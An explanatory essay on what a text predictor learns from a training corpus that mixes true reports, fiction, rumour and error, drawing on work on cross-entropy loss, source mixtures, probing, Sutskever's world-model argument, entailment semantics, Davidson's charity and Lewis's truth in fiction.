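# Which world a language model learns from text that mixes fact, fiction and falsehood

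## What a text predictor is trained on and what it is trained to do

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models. Developers train a model on an enormous body of existing writing, called the corpus, by adjusting its internal numbers to raise the probability it gives to whatever came next in the writing. Any model trained this way is a text predictor. The main example is a language model before any further training.

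No one marks which sentences are true during training. The corpus mixes encyclopaedia entries and laboratory reports with novels, rumours, state propaganda and last decade's prices, all as strings of words. A model that becomes good at continuing such text must have learned some regularity behind it. Researchers disagree about whether that regularity is how the actual world is, how things stand in each of many stories, what various people believe, or simply which sentences occur often.

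### What is in the corpus

Modern training corpora run to trillions of tokens. A token is the unit that a model reads and predicts, usually a word or part of a word. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one corpus in full, and the Allen Institute for AI released the training data together with the model. The main training stage used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. About three quarters of that mix is crawled web pages, 14 per cent is scientific PDFs and 7 per cent is computer code, according to the breakdown in *SwaFlow* (2026). English Wikipedia supplies only 0.04 per cent.

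The web portion is harder to describe because nobody wrote it to a plan. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, trained small classifiers to sort pages by topic and by format, with 24 categories of each. *FLUX* (2026) applies the same kind of sorting to another web corpus. Health is the largest topic in that corpus at 9.5 per cent, and the formats include general nonfiction (12 per cent), personal blogs (8), listicles (7.5) and news articles (5). Neither the topic nor the format labels show whether a page is accurate. Developers also filter pages for quality, but the filters that Wettig and colleagues tested rely on proxies. One scores pages on educational value, as rated by another language model, and the other scores their resemblance to a reference collection of mostly GPT-4 conversations. Such filters change the mix of pages in the corpus but don't check whether their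 claims are true.

### How text departs from the facts

Fiction is the clearest case, because its author does not intend to report anything and its readers know that. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) compares three prompts. A model completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed with "the Shire", and "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". Armstrong's walk is a fact about the physical world, Frodo's return is a fact only in Tolkien's novels, and "little star" is hardly the kind of thing that can be true. Shanahan argues that these differences do not appear in what the model itself does, which is to produce likely words. Much of the later dispute is about whether that is right.

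Honest errors and lies can look the same in text, because a writer who misremembers a date and one who invents it both write a confident sentence with the wrong date. An institution spreading propaganda can also repeat its message across thousands of pages. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples about COVID vaccines that a reader who knows the sources can tell apart: the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on studies that suggest the vaccines are safe, and the conspiracy site InfoWars, which such a reader would discount, on DNA contaminants that supposedly trigger cancer.

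An outdated statement was correct when its author wrote it. A page that names the prime minister stays online after the election, often with no date on it.

In sarcasm and hypotheticals, the writer says false things and expects the reader to recognize them as false. Someone might post "lovely weather" during a flood, or write "suppose the Moon had never formed" and then reason carefully through sentences that may all be false. The surrounding text usually shows that such passages aren't meant as fact. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites work that found an internal feature of a model that becomes strongly active on text where people are sarcastic.

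Writers in a corpus also disagree with each other. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives the example of product reviews, which are usually coherent individually but almost always contradict each other as a collection. Some of these disagreements have a right answer, such as whether a battery lasts a day, and others are matters of taste, but nothing in the corpus marks which are which.

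### The loss, and where it is lowest

Predicting text from the text before it is an old idea. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) traces it to the mathematician Andrei Markov and then to Claude Shannon, who in 1948 proposed predicting each character from a table of which characters had followed the last few. Neural networks have replaced the table, but the task is the same.

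At every position in the corpus the model gives a probability to each possible next token, and the training program compares this with the token that did come next. The penalty, or cross-entropy loss, is

loss = −log P(actual next token | context)

The loss is zero when the model gives the correct token a probability of 1. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is 1 bit at a probability of one half and 6.6 bits at one in a hundred, so confident mistakes add much more to the total. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) interprets the average loss as the number of bits per token that the text would take up in a code designed around the model's probabilities.

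Suppose that 70 per cent of the answers to a question in the corpus are correct and the rest all give the same falsehood. A model that assigns probability q to the correct answer and 1 − q to the falsehood has an average loss of −0.7 log₂ q − 0.3 log₂(1 − q). The loss is 1.00 bit at q = 0.5, 0.88 bits at q = 0.7 and 2.00 bits at q = 0.99. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the minimum is at q = 0.7. A model that puts 99 per cent on the truth therefore has a higher training loss than one that splits its probability evenly.

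The result holds in general. If p is the distribution in the corpus and q is the model's, the cross-entropy splits into two parts:

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can reduce. D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Statisticians call a loss "proper" when the true probabilities minimise it, and *Calibrating conditional risk* (2026) relies on this property of cross-entropy in its proofs. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) lists what training needs for q to match p: enough data, a network flexible enough to express the distribution, and successful optimisation.

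"True" here means true to the text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the optimal model matches its training distribution exactly, and that models may replicate the errors and half-truths that real corpora inevitably contain.

### Many sources, one predictor

A flat 70:30 split is too crude in one respect. The predictor has the whole document so far to go on, and the split in a pharmacology textbook is nothing like the split on a site that sells miracle cures. The best prediction depends on who seems to be writing:

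P(next | context) = Σₛ P(s | context) × P(next | s, context)

Here s runs over the possible sources, which may be individual people, publications, genres or the narrators of novels. A distribution of this form is a mixture, meaning that text is generated by choosing a source at random and then drawing text from it. The predicted probability of a next word is the average of the probabilities it has under each source, weighted by how probable each source is given the text so far. By Bayes' rule, each source's weight starts as its share of the corpus and rises or falls according to how probable that source made the words already seen.

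*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives this formula for language models, with hidden "concepts" in place of sources. Each training document comes from one concept that the text never names, and a predictor has to infer that concept to continue the document well. In *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), a new artificial language generates each training sequence, so a predictor can lower its loss only by inferring the language from the opening tokens.

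A small example shows how the weights move. Suppose 80 per cent of writers are reliable and state a fact correctly 95 per cent of the time, while the other 20 per cent state it correctly 30 per cent of the time. Each document has one writer, and for a given kind of writer, the accuracy of each statement is independent of the others. The chance that the first statement in a document is correct is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.82.

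Of all documents, 4 per cent have a reliable writer and open with a falsehood (0.8 × 0.05), and 14 per cent have an unreliable writer and do the same (0.2 × 0.70). If a document opens with a falsehood, the probability that its writer is reliable therefore drops from 0.80 to 0.04 / 0.18, or about 0.22. The probability that the next statement is correct becomes 0.22 × 0.95 + 0.78 × 0.30, or about 0.44.

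| Document so far | Probability that the writer is reliable | Probability that the next statement is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| One true statement | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| One false statement | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| One true, one false | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Two false statements | 0.02 | 0.31 |

After a single falsehood, the ideal predictor assigns a probability of more than one half that another will follow. That is the right prediction for this corpus, and a predictor that immediately went back to predicting true statements would have a higher loss. The example assumes, though, that the predictor already knows which statements are of the kind that unreliable writers make. With real text, it would have to learn this from the text as well.

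### The ideal, the network and the assistant

This arithmetic concerns what an ideal predictor would need to represent. What trained networks do represent, and what a finished assistant such as ChatGPT asserts, are separate questions.

The mixture formula describes an ideal predictor and constrains only its output. An impossibly large look-up table could return the right probabilities without representing any writer or fact. An argument that a good predictor must represent some particular thing therefore needs another premise, usually that a network of limited size cannot reach a low loss without a compact description of whatever produces the text.

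Trained networks fall measurably short of the ideal. A Bayesian predictor's forecasts should not drift in a predictable direction. In the table, the 0.90 that follows a true opening and the 0.44 that follows a false one, weighted by 0.82 and 0.18, average to the original 0.82. This is the martingale property, and *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate it when they learn from examples in a prompt. Networks also produce falsehoods that no source wrote. Kalai and colleagues prove that models whose probabilities match real frequencies will do this even after training on error-free text. They expect a model to invent at least a fifth of birthdays if a fifth of the birthdays in its corpus appear only once.

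To find out what a network represents, researchers examine its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes for each token when making a prediction. They train a probe, a simple classifier, to identify some property from those numbers, such as whether a statement is true. *Language Models as World Models* (Andreas, 2024) describes an experiment in which a network processed instructions to pour and mix coloured liquids in beakers. A linear probe, which is a single matrix of numbers, recovered the exact contents of about 75 per cent of the beakers from the activations. Researchers use a simple probe because a powerful one could work out the answer itself, and its success would then reveal nothing about the network.

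Probe scores still need a baseline. In the same experiment, guessing that no beaker ever changes scores 63 per cent. A probe may also read a property that plays no part in the prediction, so researchers alter the activations and check whether the output changes. Andreas adds that the facts a probe recovers often disagree with the answers the same model gives, and neither is consistently better.

A base model has been trained only to predict text. Developers then post-train it to answer questions as an assistant, giving it dialogues and adjusting it towards the responses they prefer. Ettinger and colleagues made two assistants from one base model, one that writes out its reasoning before it answers and one that answers directly. They had already included instructions and reasoning traces in the later part of the base model's training text, so the line between base model and assistant is a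 little blurred in practice. Marks and colleagues describe the assistant as one of the many characters that a base model can simulate. Such a character is usually called a persona, which *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines as the hidden characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents. Joshi and colleagues extend the term to a group of writers with shared features, which a model can infer from context and imitate.

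A hypothetical example from Shanahan shows how far post-training can change a model's output. Half the public reveres a politician named Boris Frump and the other half reviles him. A base model that continues "Boris Frump is a" is as likely to produce high praise as a crude insult. After post-training with raters who favour neutrality, it produces "a well-known politician", although neither the corpus nor Frump has changed.

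Post-training also changes a model's confidence. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which showed that the model's probabilities matched how often it was right before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, and matched less well afterwards. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared base models with their post-trained versions in five model families and found that post-training multiplied high-confidence errors on obscure facts by 10 to 35. But post-training also removes some errors learned from the corpus, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. An assistant's answer, right or wrong, is therefore poor evidence of what its base model learned from the corpus.

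### Five views

The answers on offer to the question of what a text predictor comes to model reduce to five.

- Accurate prediction requires a model of the actual world.
- A predictor models many possible narrated worlds, a narrated world being the state of affairs that a text presents as holding, whether or not it is actual.
- What a predictor models is the differing beliefs of the many people who wrote the corpus.
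- Truth emerges inside the model as a hidden variable, something that the text never states but that helps to explain it, and this variable separates reliable writers from unreliable ones.
- A predictor follows whatever the corpus repeats often and consistently, true or not.

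## The view that prediction requires a model of the actual world

On this view, a network can predict text well only by working out what the text is about. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known statement of it in March 2023, in a public conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA. Sutskever said that to compress the statistical correlations in text really well, a network has to learn "some representation of the process that produced the text", even though it may seem to learn only the correlations when it predicts the next word. He went on to say, "This text is actually a projection of the world" (transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023).

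A projection, such as a shadow, keeps part of an object's shape and loses the rest. Sutskever thought that the network recovers more and more of the original, including people's hopes, motives and situations. Miessler's *Ilya Explains How LLMs Create a World Model* quotes him calling the result a "compressed, abstract, usable representation". This representation becomes more accurate as prediction improves, because naming the culprit on the last page of a detective novel requires following the plot.

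He held that prediction alone does not make a model truthful and that post-training is needed for that, a qualification that summaries of his remark tend to omit. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) reports the same division into two stages. His claim is therefore about what the network represents, so a base model that repeats a falsehood does not refute it.

Sutskever's early evidence came from a small network that OpenAI trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its units came to track whether a review was positive or negative, although the network had not been trained to classify sentiment. This supports the idea that good prediction uncovers hidden variables. But this variable was the reviewer's attitude, and a pleased reviewer can be wrong about the product. The process that produces a text includes both the world and a writer, so a representation of that process may include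 the writer as well as the world.

### Why writers' reports point to a shared world

People who have never met write about the same eclipses, elections and rivers, and their reports agree far more often than they would by chance. On this view, a network of limited size benefits from using that agreement, and the most compact way to do so is to store what the reports agree on once and treat each report as a copy that may contain errors. The reports usually agree because the facts they describe are real. Some text, such as the logs of weather stations and web servers, records facts with almost no human writer involved.

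The argument still holds when the text includes fiction and lies, because both take most of their content from the actual world. A novelist who sets a murder in Paris invents the victim and the murderer but keeps the Seine, gravity and the effects of arsenic. The philosopher David Lewis built this kind of borrowing into his account of truth in fiction. A liar who hopes to be believed also changes as few facts as possible.

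In Andreas's account, a story describes a situation that changes step by step, and the rules of physics and social life, not of language, determine which changes can happen. To continue the story, a predictor can infer the present situation, work out what might happen next and put that into words. Andreas suggests that this may be the only really reliable way to generate text.

In his example, a short story, Janet and Penny are shopping for a present for Jack. Janet suggests a top, and Penny objects that Jack already has one. In 2020 the language model GPT-3 continued the story by having Penny say that Jack will get a top and Janet offer again to buy it. The continuation is grammatical and uses the right speakers, but the conversation makes no sense. A predictor that tracked who owns what would have given that continuation a lower probability.

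Jack and his situation are fictional, but the rule that people avoid buying someone a second copy of the same toy comes from actual life. The view is most convincing for general regularities like this one, because nearly all text depends on them, whether or not its characters are real. It is harder to defend for particular facts, such as the date of a battle, as a calculation shows.

### What a hundred reports cost

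Suppose 100 writers each report a fact, such as a year or a length, that has 1,000 equally likely values. Each writer is right 90 per cent of the time. Their errors are independent and spread evenly over the 999 wrong values.

Encoding each of the 100 reports separately takes log₂ 1,000, or 9.97, bits per report, for a total of about 997 bits. Encoding the fact once and then listing the deviations from it takes fewer bits.

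| Part of the code | Bits |
|---|---|
| The fact, stated once | 10.0 |
| Which reports are right and which are wrong (100 × 0.469) | 46.9 |
| What the wrong reports say (10 × 9.96) | 99.6 |
| Total | 156.5 |

The second code is less than a sixth of the length of the first. Since cross-entropy loss is a code length, a predictor can achieve the same reduction while processing the reports in order. The first report takes 10 bits. A second report that agrees with it takes 0.3 bits, because the predictor gives that value a probability of 0.81. Once the value is nearly certain from the reports alone, each further correct report adds 0.15 bits and each wrong one adds about 13.3.

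Experiments can test whether trained networks store a fact once and use it in many contexts. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses a 2022 experiment on the language model GPT-J. The researchers found a middle layer that was especially important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and altered it so that the model produced "Rome". The altered model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, which is consistent with the model storing the fact once. However, the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not bring up the Eiffel Tower, so whatever the researchers changed worked in only one direction.

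### The same saving from a rumour

Now suppose all 100 writers repeat one false rumour, with the same 10 per cent rate of slips. Encoding the rumour once takes 10 bits, and listing the slips takes another 146.5. The total is again 156.5 bits, because the calculation does not depend on whether the shared value is true.

Code length does not distinguish the truth from a rumour when the text mixes them. If 60 writers give the true value and 40 give the rumour, with no slips, a code can state both values in 20 bits and record who says which in another 97. The total is 117 bits, and it would be the same if the 60 were the ones who believed the rumour. The argument shows that a good predictor benefits from a shared variable, but not yet that the variable is the truth.

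A defender of the view can also point out that facts are connected. The true length of a bridge helps to determine how long it takes to walk across, how much steel it contains and how it looks on a map. A predictor that uses the true length saves up to 10 more bits on each figure that follows from it, whereas the rumoured length gives the wrong answer for all of them. Most rumours get one fact wrong and leave related facts unchanged, so a compact model can use the true value in more predictions.

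This is a good reason to expect truth to have an advantage, but the advantage depends on the kind of falsehood. If the people who spread the rumour also change the walking times and maps to match it, the false system compresses as well as the true one. Researchers have tested this possibility with deliberately contradictory corpora. Even an isolated rumour stays in the model, because the model has to predict the pages that repeat it.

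### Recovering entailment from an ideal model

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which they took to be a relation between language and something outside it. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) responded in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* by considering one part of meaning, entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. They proved that, under certain assumptions about speakers, one can work out which sentences entail which from the probabilities of texts.

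In their simplest case, speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Suppose a third of speakers think John has no cats, a third think he has one and a third think he has two. Each speaker chooses with equal probability among the options that fit their belief. They can always stop, and they can say "John has at least one cat" or "John has at least two cats" if they believe it.

A speaker who says "at least two cats" must believe there are two cats, and is equally likely to say "at least one" next or to repeat "at least two", with probability 1/3 each. A speaker who says "at least one" might believe there is only one cat. This speaker says "at least two" next with probability 0.13 and repeats "at least one" with probability 0.43. In general, x entails y exactly when a speaker who has said x is as likely to say y next as to say x again. A model with the right probabilities would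 therefore encode the fact that "at least two cats" entails "at least one cat", even if it had no experience of cats.

Real people don't pick true sentences at random, so the main theorem uses cooperative speakers. These are called Gricean, after the philosopher Paul Grice, and they try to be informative while keeping things short. For them the test is

p(x, then y) / p(x, then stop) = p(y, then y) / p(y, then stop)

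On the right-hand side, y follows itself and adds no information. If y is equally redundant after x, then x must already contain it. An erratum followed, because a pair of rare sentences that nearly contradict each other can also pass the test.

An ideal model has exact probabilities, which sentence counts from a corpus approximate poorly. Merrill and colleagues estimated that counts would suffice for four-word sentences with about 10¹⁰ training sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's corpus, but that ten-word sentences would take about 10¹⁷, or ten million such corpora. A model that generalises from its training text might need much less. In an experiment with an artificial language of seven utterances and three possible worlds, even a simple model that used only the last few utterances distinguished entailed from non-entailed pairs better than raw counts did.

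The proof gives less support than it may seem to the view that a predictor models the actual world, because the "worlds" in the proof are speakers' belief states. The paper's examples are a semi-legendary Viking hero and a Reddit user reviewing a coffee maker. The paper also points out that its assumption requires speakers to say what they believe, not what is true. If everybody were wrong about John's cats, every entailment would be the same. The ideal model learns which sentences entail which and how common each belief state is among writers, but not which belief state matches the actual world.

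### The test on real models

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, ran the test on actual language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. They took pairs of sentences that people had labelled as entailing or not, and computed the score from each model's probabilities. The scores separated the two groups better than chance on all the general benchmarks. Models that predicted text more accurately tended to separate them better, as one would expect from Sutskever's argument.

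According to the theory, an entailed sentence should be an unlikely continuation, because cooperative speakers avoid redundancy. But the models gave entailed sentences a higher probability than the theory allowed, so the test detected entailment only when the sign of its score was reversed. The exceptions were sentences that tested the connectives "and" and "or", which followed the direction the theory predicted.

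To find out why, they looked for redundant sentences in books, Wikipedia, news, Yelp reviews and Yahoo! Answers. Between 0.24 and 1.9 per cent of the sentences they examined followed logically from the five sentences before them. If speakers were consistently cooperative, the share should be below one in 20,000, by a conservative estimate. People repeat themselves for emphasis or to sum up. One restaurant reviewer, for example, described at length how watery and salty the oysters were, then added that they had been fairly disappointing.

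So real models pick up something about meaning, but not in the way the theorem describes. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that people state conclusions after giving reasons for them, although extra repetition alone did not account for the reversal. They also allow that the models' errors in estimating probabilities might be responsible. Either way, the 2022 proof depends on assumptions about speakers that do not fit the people who wrote the corpus.

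### When true assertions are not enough

In an earlier paper, *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) proved limits on what a learner could work out from assertions, by which they meant statements that two expressions have the same value in some context. Programmers often write these when they test code, as in "assert x == 3". To make the task as easy as possible, the researchers let the learner ask about any two expressions in any context and always get a correct answer.

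If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as "2 + 6" does in arithmetic, this is enough. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and uses the first one that equals the expression as the expression's standard form. Two expressions have the same meaning if they have the same standard form.

A learner may be unable to work out what an expression means when its value depends on context. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of short programs that check whether a number n, written in the program, is smaller than a secret number M. M can also be infinite, in which case the check always succeeds. Suppose the learner tries every n up to a million and the check succeeds each time. M may be infinite, or it may be 1,000,001. Trying more numbers leaves the same ambiguity, so no finite set of answers determines what the check means. The researchers also sketched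 an English version in which a text mentions "a number" and then says that some n is less than "it".

The researchers do not claim to have proved anything about natural languages. Their standard is also strict, since the learner has to be right in every context, however large. If n has an upper limit, the learner can find M quickly by repeatedly halving the range. A text predictor can have a low average loss even if it is wrong about numbers that nobody writes. The greater difficulty for the world-model view is that the researchers' assumptions favor the learner. Even perfectly truthful assertions can leave meaning open, and a corpus comes from writers who make mistakes and sometimes lie.

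### Davidson's argument from charity

The philosopher Donald Davidson gave a reason to think that writers must be right about most things. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974), he imagines watching a ketch sail past while a friend admires "that handsome yawl". The friend may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, but if he has good eyes and a clear view, he more likely uses the word "yawl" differently.

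Davidson thought that all interpretation works like this. We can't tell what people mean without knowing what they believe, or the reverse, so we have to assume that they mostly believe what is true and assign meanings to their sentences on that basis. This is the principle of charity. He thought that to understand others at all, "we must count them right in most matters". By 1983 he was arguing that "most of a person's beliefs must be true" (quoted in *Davidson and coherence*, 2012).

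If Davidson is right, the people who wrote the corpus have largely true beliefs, which is a premise the world-model view needs. But those true beliefs are mostly too mundane to write down, such as the belief that a chair will hold one's weight. People write about what is new, disputed or invented, so the share of truth in the corpus may be lower than in its writers' beliefs. The principle of charity is also compatible with nearly everyone being wrong about any particular question.

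A further difficulty is that an interpreter judges whether speakers are right by the interpreter's own beliefs, so two people who share a mistake will not notice it. Davidson once tried to solve this problem by imagining an omniscient interpreter, who would also have to find most of our beliefs true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, he came to regret the device and dropped it from his later work.

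A text predictor is only partly in the position of Davidson's interpreter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides charity into the assumptions that a speaker's beliefs are coherent and that basic beliefs are about the things that cause them. A predictor can use coherence, for example to detect that one writer's "yawl" has its small mast where other writers put it on a ketch. But unlike Davidson's interpreter, a predictor trained only on text cannot look at the boat and has only more descriptions of boats to go on.

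The argument works even less well when the model is the one being interpreted. Davidson starts from the sentences that a speaker holds true, but giving a sentence a high probability is not the same as holding it true, and a base model continues a flat-earth pamphlet as readily as a physics textbook. Davidson also thought that having thoughts requires the right kind of history. He denied that an exact copy of himself, created by lightning in a swamp, would have thoughts, because nothing in its past would connect it with the things it seemed to talk about. A language model's past does connect it with eclipses and rivers, but indirectly, through the people who wrote about them.

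Chalmers points out that researchers who interpret an AI system have far more evidence than Davidson's interpreter, who sees only behaviour. They can also examine the system's weights, activations and training history. On one common theory of representation, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about under the relevant conditions, which may be the conditions of training. Where writers are generally right, a state that carries information about what they say also carries information about the facts, and the theory gives no clear reason to say that it represents one rather than the other. The two differ only where many writers share a mistake.

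## The view that a predictor models many possible narrated worlds

On the narrated-worlds view, sending Frodo home to the Shire is ordinary behavior for a text predictor. The text so far indicates what state of affairs the writer is presenting, and a good predictor continues in line with it. A news report indicates the actual world, which is one candidate among many. The mixture formula expresses this view if narrated worlds replace sources.

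### Simulators and their characters

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a base model as a simulator and the characters in its output as simulacra. The idea comes from a 2022 essay on the LessWrong forum, which compares the network to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a student who passes an exam and one who fails it, so failing reflects the student's knowledge rather than the laws. Similarly, a false sentence in the output may show only that the character is ignorant or dishonest.

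The game of 20 questions shows how a language model differs from an actor playing a part. In the game, one person picks an object and another tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. A chatbot answering the questions makes each answer fit the earlier ones without first picking an object. If the guesser gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot might name a zebra. If the guesser regenerates that reply, the chatbot might name a camel, which also fits all the answers.

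Shanahan and colleagues say a predictor models a superposition of possible narrated worlds, meaning a probability distribution over everything that fits the text so far. They think the character the model plays is also a superposition, which the conversation narrows down but never fully settles. Each possible next token opens a branch, which they treat as a distinct "world".

No fact determines which object the chatbot "thought of", but nearly every well-informed character would say that the capital of France is Paris, so the chatbot gives that answer. If a model's training ended before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022, Shanahan and colleagues would expect it to name France as the champions, because a knowledgeable person would have done so after the 2018 final. The narrated world in this case is the actual world as it was a few years earlier.

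Shanahan and colleagues also suggest regenerating a false answer many times to find out why it is false. Wide variation indicates that the model is making things up, while repetition of the same falsehood indicates incorrect information in its weights. But that information is incorrect about the actual world, so even this account seems to need a store of facts that many characters share. The account also leaves open whether a model explicitly represents its simulacra.

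### Conversation as make-believe

The philosopher Kendall Walton explained fiction by what its audience does with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) illustrates his theory with children who pretend that tree stumps are bears. The stumps are props, which guide what the children imagine, and a novel is a prop for its readers. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that a chatbot's replies are props too. The user imagines a conversation with a helpful assistant, and the model helps determine how that conversation would go.

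Ruyant asks what a language model is a model of. A map of Lisbon represents Lisbon, even if a tourist uses it in Brussels. Developers train language models on text, not measurements of the world, and name them after language. The tokens are often fragments that stand for nothing outside language, such as "und", "es" and "ired" for "undesired". Ruyant concludes that a language model represents the kind of text its makers consider appropriate, and that people who treat its output as a direct description of the world are misusing it.

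The point about tokens is weak, since the letters of a printed word don't stand for anything either. The rest of the argument is about what users are entitled to infer from the output, not what a network must compute to predict well. Ruyant accepts that people can learn about the world indirectly, through what the model captures about language. The make-believe can also end, for instance when someone sends an email that a chatbot drafted.

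### Lewis on truth in a story

A continuation of a story has to fit more than the text has stated. Even if no Sherlock Holmes story mentions how many nostrils Holmes has, a new chapter that gave him three would be wrong. Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, proposed a rule for what is true in a story. It starts with the possible worlds, or complete ways things could be, in which someone tells the story as known fact. Whatever holds in the ones that differ least from some standard is true in the story.

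Lewis considers only worlds where the narrator tells the story as known fact, in order to deal with stories that match real events by coincidence. If a real detective had by chance had all of Holmes's adventures, the stories would still be fiction, because Conan Doyle did not know about him.

His first analysis compares worlds by how much they differ from the actual world. A statement is true in a story if, among the worlds where a narrator tells the story as known fact, some world where the statement holds is closer to the actual world than any where it fails. Badura and Berto, in *Truth in Fiction, Impossible Worlds, and Belief Revision*, apply this kind of reasoning to *Wuthering Heights*. The text does not describe Heathcliff's clothes at his last meeting with Catherine, so he could be dressed as a circus clown without contradicting it, but that would be a needless departure from eighteenth-century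 England. Some questions have no answer, because worlds where Frodo has an even number of hairs on his feet are as close as worlds where the number is odd, so neither is true in the story.

The second analysis measures how far a world differs from what the author's community openly believed, meaning the beliefs that nearly everyone held, that nearly everyone thought nearly everyone held, and so on. Lewis takes each world in which all those beliefs are true and makes the same comparison from there. On this analysis, the Sun goes round the Earth in a medieval tale that never mentions astronomy.

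The choice between the two analyses can affect whether Holmes solved a case. In "The Adventure of the Speckled Band", he concludes that a Russell's viper killed the victim after climbing a bell rope. Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014) quotes Carl Gans's 1970 objection that this snake cannot climb ropes, so either it reached the victim some other way or the case is still open. On the first analysis, Gans has a point. On the second, Holmes solved the case if Conan Doyle's readers took it for granted that such snakes climb. The rest of the story is written as if Holmes is right, so a predictor that corrected his zoology would have a higher loss.

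Some stories fit no possible world. Watson's single war wound is in his shoulder in one Holmes story and in his leg in another. Since nobody can know an impossible story as fact, a strict reading of either analysis would make every statement true in the Holmes stories. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, preferred to split such a work into consistent parts and count as true whatever is true in any part. It is then true in the stories that Watson was wounded in the shoulder, and true that he was wounded in the leg, but not true that he was wounded in both. A predictor can do much the same by following whichever story it is continuing.

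Lewis's possible worlds can't account for Graham Priest's story *Sylvan's Box*, whose narrator opens a box that is empty and also has a figurine in it. The contradiction is the point of the story, but it doesn't make everything true in the story. Badura and Berto therefore add impossible worlds to Lewis's possible ones. For a text predictor, a narrated world is better understood as a partial description, which can have gaps and sometimes contradictions.

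### What a conversation leaves open

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker used possible worlds to describe ordinary conversation. Speakers' common ground is what they jointly take for granted, and the conversation leaves open every world compatible with it. When someone asserts something and nobody objects, the worlds where it is false are ruled out. *A Pragmatic Framework for Truth in Fiction* (Bonomi and Zucchi, 2003) extends this account to conversation about stories, which selects from a second set of worlds derived from the first. Two people can therefore discuss where Holmes lived without giving up their shared belief that he never existed.

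A text predictor also narrows down the possible worlds sentence by sentence, but it should rarely rule one out completely, because narrators lie and make mistakes, and a document that begins as a history may turn out to be a novel.

### A story set in Victorian London

Suppose a text opens with a description of London in November 1888. Of all texts that open this way, 70 per cent are histories and 30 per cent are detective stories. The next sentence mentions a pneumatic railway from Charing Cross to Greenwich, which never existed. If that sentence is 100 times as likely in a story as in a history, the probability that the text is a story rises to 30 / 30.7, or about 98 per cent.

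According to the next part of the text, someone murdered a banker in Greenwich at ten past nine, and witnesses saw his nephew at Charing Cross at nine. Several continuations are now likely, for different reasons.

| Continuation | What makes it likely | An edit that would make it unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| The inspector rejects the nephew's alibi | The invented railway | Delete the sentence about the railway |
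| The nephew paid his fare in shillings and pence | Real London in 1888 | Move the story to Paris |
| An amateur solves the case before the police do | The conventions of detective stories | Turn it into a report of police statistics |

The reasons overlap. The railway ruins the alibi only because the real Greenwich is about five miles from the real Charing Cross, and a cab took most of an hour to make the journey. Fog is likely for both historical and literary reasons, since London was often foggy and fog is even more common in detective stories.

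Genre is a problem for Lewis's first analysis. In his example, a story features a dragon called Scrulch and doesn't mention fire. Readers assume that Scrulch breathes fire, even though a world where he doesn't is closer to ours, which has no fire-breathing animals. Lewis later explained this using Walton's idea of make-believe. Readers pretend to learn history from storytellers and, like real historians, combine several sources, so they apply what they have "learned" about other dragons to Scrulch. A text predictor is well placed to combine sources this way because it has trained on thousands of dragon stories.

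### The objection from a shared default

The sentence about the railway makes it almost certain that the text is fiction, yet most of the predictions stay the same. Victoria is still queen, the Thames still flows east, and people who fall from roofs still get hurt. If the actual world were only one candidate among many, ruling it out should have changed much more. The candidates are so similar because writers create nearly all of them by changing a few things about the actual world.

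In *The Real Foundation of Fictional Worlds*, Friend defends a principle of this kind for human readers. Everything true in the real world is also true in a story, unless something about the work excludes it. A change to one fact leaves unrelated facts in place. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the Earth is a supercomputer that mice commissioned, but readers still use ordinary psychology to explain how Arthur Dent and the aliens react.

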